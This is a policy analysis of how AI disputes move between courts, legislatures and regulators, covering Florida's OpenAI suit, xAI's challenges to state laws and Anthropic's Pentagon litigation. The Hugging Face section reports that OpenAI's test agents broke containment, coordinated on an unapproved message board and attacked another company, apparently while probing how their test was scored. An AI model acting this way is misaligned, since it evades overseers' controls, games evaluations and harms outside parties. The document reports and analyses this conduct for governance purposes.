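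A free speech defense could defeat parts of these requests even if the plaintiffs proved everything else. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, OpenAI has already relied on the First Amendment in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, where a widow argues that the amendment can't shield the company's conduct. The strongest precedent against Florida is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota had used a public nuisance law to shut down a newspaper, and the US Supreme Court held that the state couldn't suppress publication in advance in this way. If a chatbot's words count as speech, a ban on first-person language would be very hard to defend, because it would directly control what the chatbot can say.

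A limit on training is easier to defend because its purpose is to prevent break-ins and loss of control, regardless of what the model might say. The same is true of an order requiring OpenAI to keep its agents off the internet until an outside expert had checked their containment. Such an order would respond to harm that has already occurred, and a judge could tell whether OpenAI had complied. It would do little about biological weapons, and OpenAI could still build a more capable model as long as it kept the model contained.

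## How disputes move between arenas, and what is settled on the way

Florida could cite the Hugging Face break-in in its motion against OpenAI because OpenAI and outside investigators had already published accounts of it. By the end of 2026, the incident had also reached the Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and courts in other states. Other disputes over AI have moved from a legislature to a court and back, or from a contract negotiation to two courts at once.

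### Venue shopping

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe "venue shopping", in which people who lose in one institution take the issue to another with different rules and participants. The losers often have to describe the issue differently, because each institution handles only some kinds of question. In the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly congressional committee controlled nuclear power policy and treated nuclear power mainly as a promising technology. Opponents later took the issue to licensing hearings, courts, state regulators and other committees as a question of safety and the environment. By the end of the 1970s, utilities had stopped ordering reactors, though rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed.

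Parties to AI disputes redescribe them in the same way. Florida presents the danger from rogue agents partly as an unfair trade practice, because its consumer law covers such practices. xAI challenged a Colorado law on discrimination as a restriction on speech.

A dispute can move to a new arena without being decided. To tell whether a move made progress, it helps to ask whether anyone is bound who wasn't bound before, and whether someone has established a fact that decision-makers in the next arena rely on. If neither has happened, the dispute has only moved. This test doesn't show whether a new duty is a good one, and it misses moves that release someone from a duty without binding anyone new.

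### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident.

OpenAI published that report on 26 August, the same day as separate reports by the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

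The dispute then moved to Congress. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating the breach. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing continued after the company detected the agents' behaviour. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate queries, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

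The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating AI companies. On 14 October it sent subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic (PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*). It wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies. The agency reportedly also plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

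| Date in 2026 | Step | Anyone newly bound? | Fact established for the next arena? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI traces it to its own agents | No | Yes: who was responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | No | Yes: how many agents took part and how they communicated |
| 10 September | Hawley opens his investigation | No, since a senator's letter doesn't compel an answer | Not yet |
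| 28 September to November | Florida, eight other states and California ask courts for orders | Not until a judge makes an order | Not until a court tests the evidence |
| 14 October | The FTC sends its subpoenas | Yes: OpenAI and Anthropic must produce documents | Not yet |

The published reports did the most to move the dispute forward, although they were not binding. Without them, the states would have had to sue before trying to obtain the evidence from OpenAI. But the outside investigators depended on OpenAI's records, so the states started with facts that the company had been willing to share.

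The subpoenas reduce that dependence. If OpenAI refused to comply, the FTC could ask a federal judge to compel it. But the FTC generally has to keep the documents confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless the agency sues or settles. The agency can share them with state attorneys general who promise to keep them confidential, which could help the states' cases even if the FTC never brings one of its own.

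The breach was not the only reason for the FTC's inquiry. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the inquiry only to the summer, and Axios has reported that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

Neither federal inquiry appears to have produced public findings by early December. The FTC's inquiry could still lead to a binding decision. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first act of deception, but it can negotiate a consent order, which turns the company's promises into enforceable duties, often for 20 years. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. A similar order could require OpenAI to keep its agents contained during tests and let an outside assessor check that it does. The FTC would first need a plausible consumer protection claim.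 As in Florida's suit, that claim is easier to make about a misleading safety promise than about a dangerous training run.

Hawley's party loses control of the Senate in January 2027, so Democrats will decide whether a committee pursues his questions with subpoenas. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. That deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but a company that ignored the request would break no law.

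New officials may also take over some of the state cases. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas, two of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new attorneys general could press the suits harder, settle them or drop them.

Five months after the attack, the public knew a great deal about what had happened, and two companies had to hand over documents. OpenAI had changed how it trains and tests its models, partly through its September pause, but no one outside the company had yet ordered it to make such changes.

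### Two state laws that xAI attacked

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, would have required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law did not address frontier risk, but it is relevant here because a lawsuit helped to stop it without any judge deciding whether it was valid.

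Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law with reservations and urged legislators to revise it. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

xAI sued Colorado in federal court in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later that month. Before the end of April, the parties had agreed that Colorado would not enforce the law for the time being. In May the legislature repealed it and passed a lighter one, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care. Instead, it mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in an important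 decision about them, and to give them ways to correct errors and ask for human review.

On the first question of the displacement test, the move to court bound only the state, and only temporarily. Developers avoided a duty that had not yet taken effect, though the legislature later created new, narrower duties that were binding. On the second question, the case established almost nothing, because no court decided whether a duty to prevent discrimination by AI restricts speech. The next state to pass such a law will face the same argument with no more guidance than Colorado had.

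Colorado's politicians had been trying to weaken the law for two years, and might have done so that spring even without the challenge from xAI and the Justice Department. The suit probably strengthened those who wanted a lighter law, because keeping the existing one meant spending public money to defend a law that the governor had never fully supported.

xAI did less well against a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. The company asked a federal court for an injunction against it, and the judge refused. xAI appealed, and in July 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal because the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

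The law already bound xAI before the judge's refusal, which didn't finally settle whether the law is constitutional. But xAI had to keep obeying the law it had gone to court to escape. The crucial difference from Colorado is that California kept defending its law. A state that agrees to a freeze gives the challenger much of what an injunction would provide, without requiring it to show that it is likely to win.

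### Anthropic against the federal government

A customer can also challenge a developer's own limits. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations broke down early in 2026 (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Neither use is among the three frontier risks, but the Pentagon could similarly challenge a limit that concerns one of them, such as a safeguard against cyberattack.

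The government did more than end a contract. Trump banned Anthropic's technology across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the government typically reserves that label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. One directive forbade companies in the defence supply chain to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to government contracts.

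Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the Pentagon issued separate designations under two statutes. The company therefore couldn't bring the whole dispute to one court. It challenged one designation before a trial judge in San Francisco and the other directly before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
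| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction against the government | April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Effect | The government can't apply the designation | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

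Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, asking the judge to remove the designation and make agencies withdraw the directives based on it. Judge Rita Lin's preliminary injunction barred the administration from applying the label while the case continued, and she called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026)). The injunction also paused the wider ban. Within two weeks, the government filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Mealey's *Department Of War Appeals Injunction Over Anthropic Supply Chain Designation* (2026)). On 27 April, that court put the appeal on hold at both sides' request to await the decision in Washington.

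In August Lin made the injunction permanent. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) sets out her three grounds: the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had in effect barred it from federal work without notice or a hearing, and had gone beyond the statute. The government's whole technical case was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. It assumed that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery, a claim the government later abandoned. Lin cancelled the designation, the ban on outside business and the orders that nine agencies had issued.

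The judge did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* quotes her as writing that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also rejected Anthropic's claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps, and its argument that the government had violated the separation of powers.

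The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later without disputing Lin's account of the facts. Its majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, but held that a designation under the second statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The Pentagon had to show only that its concern was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required a malicious motive.

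Lin found that Anthropic had no hostile intent, and the next court accepted that finding, but it did not help Anthropic because intent was irrelevant under the second statute. A fact settled in one arena helps in the next only if it is relevant under the rules there, which complicates the displacement test.

The ruling in San Francisco bound a new party, the federal government. Lin kept the power to enforce her order, so the agencies couldn't simply reissue their bans. The government had 60 days to appeal the final judgment. MeriTalk reported about eight months after the designation that the ruling was still in place.

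On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the result.

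Anthropic has kept its limits on Claude's use but lost the Pentagon as a customer. No court ordered the company to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it did not back down. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, and it can make contractors keep them out of defence work. It can also seek another supplier without the same limits, so Anthropic's refusal does not prevent the Pentagon from using AI for these purposes.

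The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect safeguards more generally. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies may be able to use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with their operational needs. A developer that stops its model from writing attack code might then have to weigh that safeguard against its defence business. This raises *B*, the gain from dropping the safeguard, in the earlier condition for keeping a costly rule. A very capable model gives its developer some leverage, however. While defending the ban in court, the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Lin cited this as evidence that the government didn't really see the company as a saboteur.

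FedScoop also describes a separate dispute that came closer to a federal decision on frontier risk. In June the administration used export controls to restrict Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, out of concern that the models could get around their security restrictions. It lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with Anthropic. Export law covers technology that goes abroad or to foreign nationals, so it doesn't give the government a general power to license new models. Still, someone other than the developer had made an enforceable decision about specific models. The decision failed the reversal test because the administration could lift the controls as easily as it had imposed them.

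### How Congress could undo state duties

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state AI laws by statute, which lawyers call preemption. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than the federal law does, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state rules. For example, if Congress required developers to report incidents within five days, either kind could displace California's 15-day deadline, but only a ceiling could displace New York's 72-hour deadline.

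Preemption can therefore strengthen or weaken regulation, depending on the federal duties that come with it. Strong duties would bind developers in all 50 states, including those with no frontier law, but a ceiling without them would release developers from state law and put nothing in its place. Congress came close to enacting such a ceiling in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

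The administration then tried other routes. The December 2025 executive order, which set up the task force that can sue states, also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, made a more balanced proposal. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk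 transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

Much would depend on the meaning of "new". If it meant duties that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53 would stay in force, but California might be unable to add the duties on monitoring models in training that OpenAI proposed in August. If it meant any duty beyond those in the federal law, parts of SB 53 could lose force as well. Illinois's audit requirement would be a difficult case under the first reading, because the state has already passed it but it doesn't apply until 2028. Developers would have strong reason to take these questions to court, and a judge might suspend the state duties in the meantime.

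The November elections changed the bill's direction. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would instead set a floor and let stronger state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

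Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to help. Trump could then veto the bill, and Democrats voting together would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) concludes that the new Congress can investigate, fund and delay, but probably can't enact a different AI policy without the president's signature.

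Other proposals go further than the FRONTIER Act. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers in federal court when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person. The bill would not preempt state law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to adopt risk frameworks, and some bipartisan interest in requiring kill switches. An audit before release could be the first general federal check on new models, but its effect would depend on whether developers could still release a model that failed.

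The same veto players that make such laws hard to pass now protect the state laws. A federal ceiling would have to pass a Democratic House whose members mostly want a floor, and a floor would need the signature of a president who has resisted binding safety rules. If neither side gives way, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws remain in force. The most likely exception is a deal in which Democrats accept some preemption in return for federal duties, perhaps attached to a defence or spending bill that Congress has to pass. The Justice Department can also keep challenging state laws in court without Congress, and in Colorado it achieved its aim without winning a ruling.
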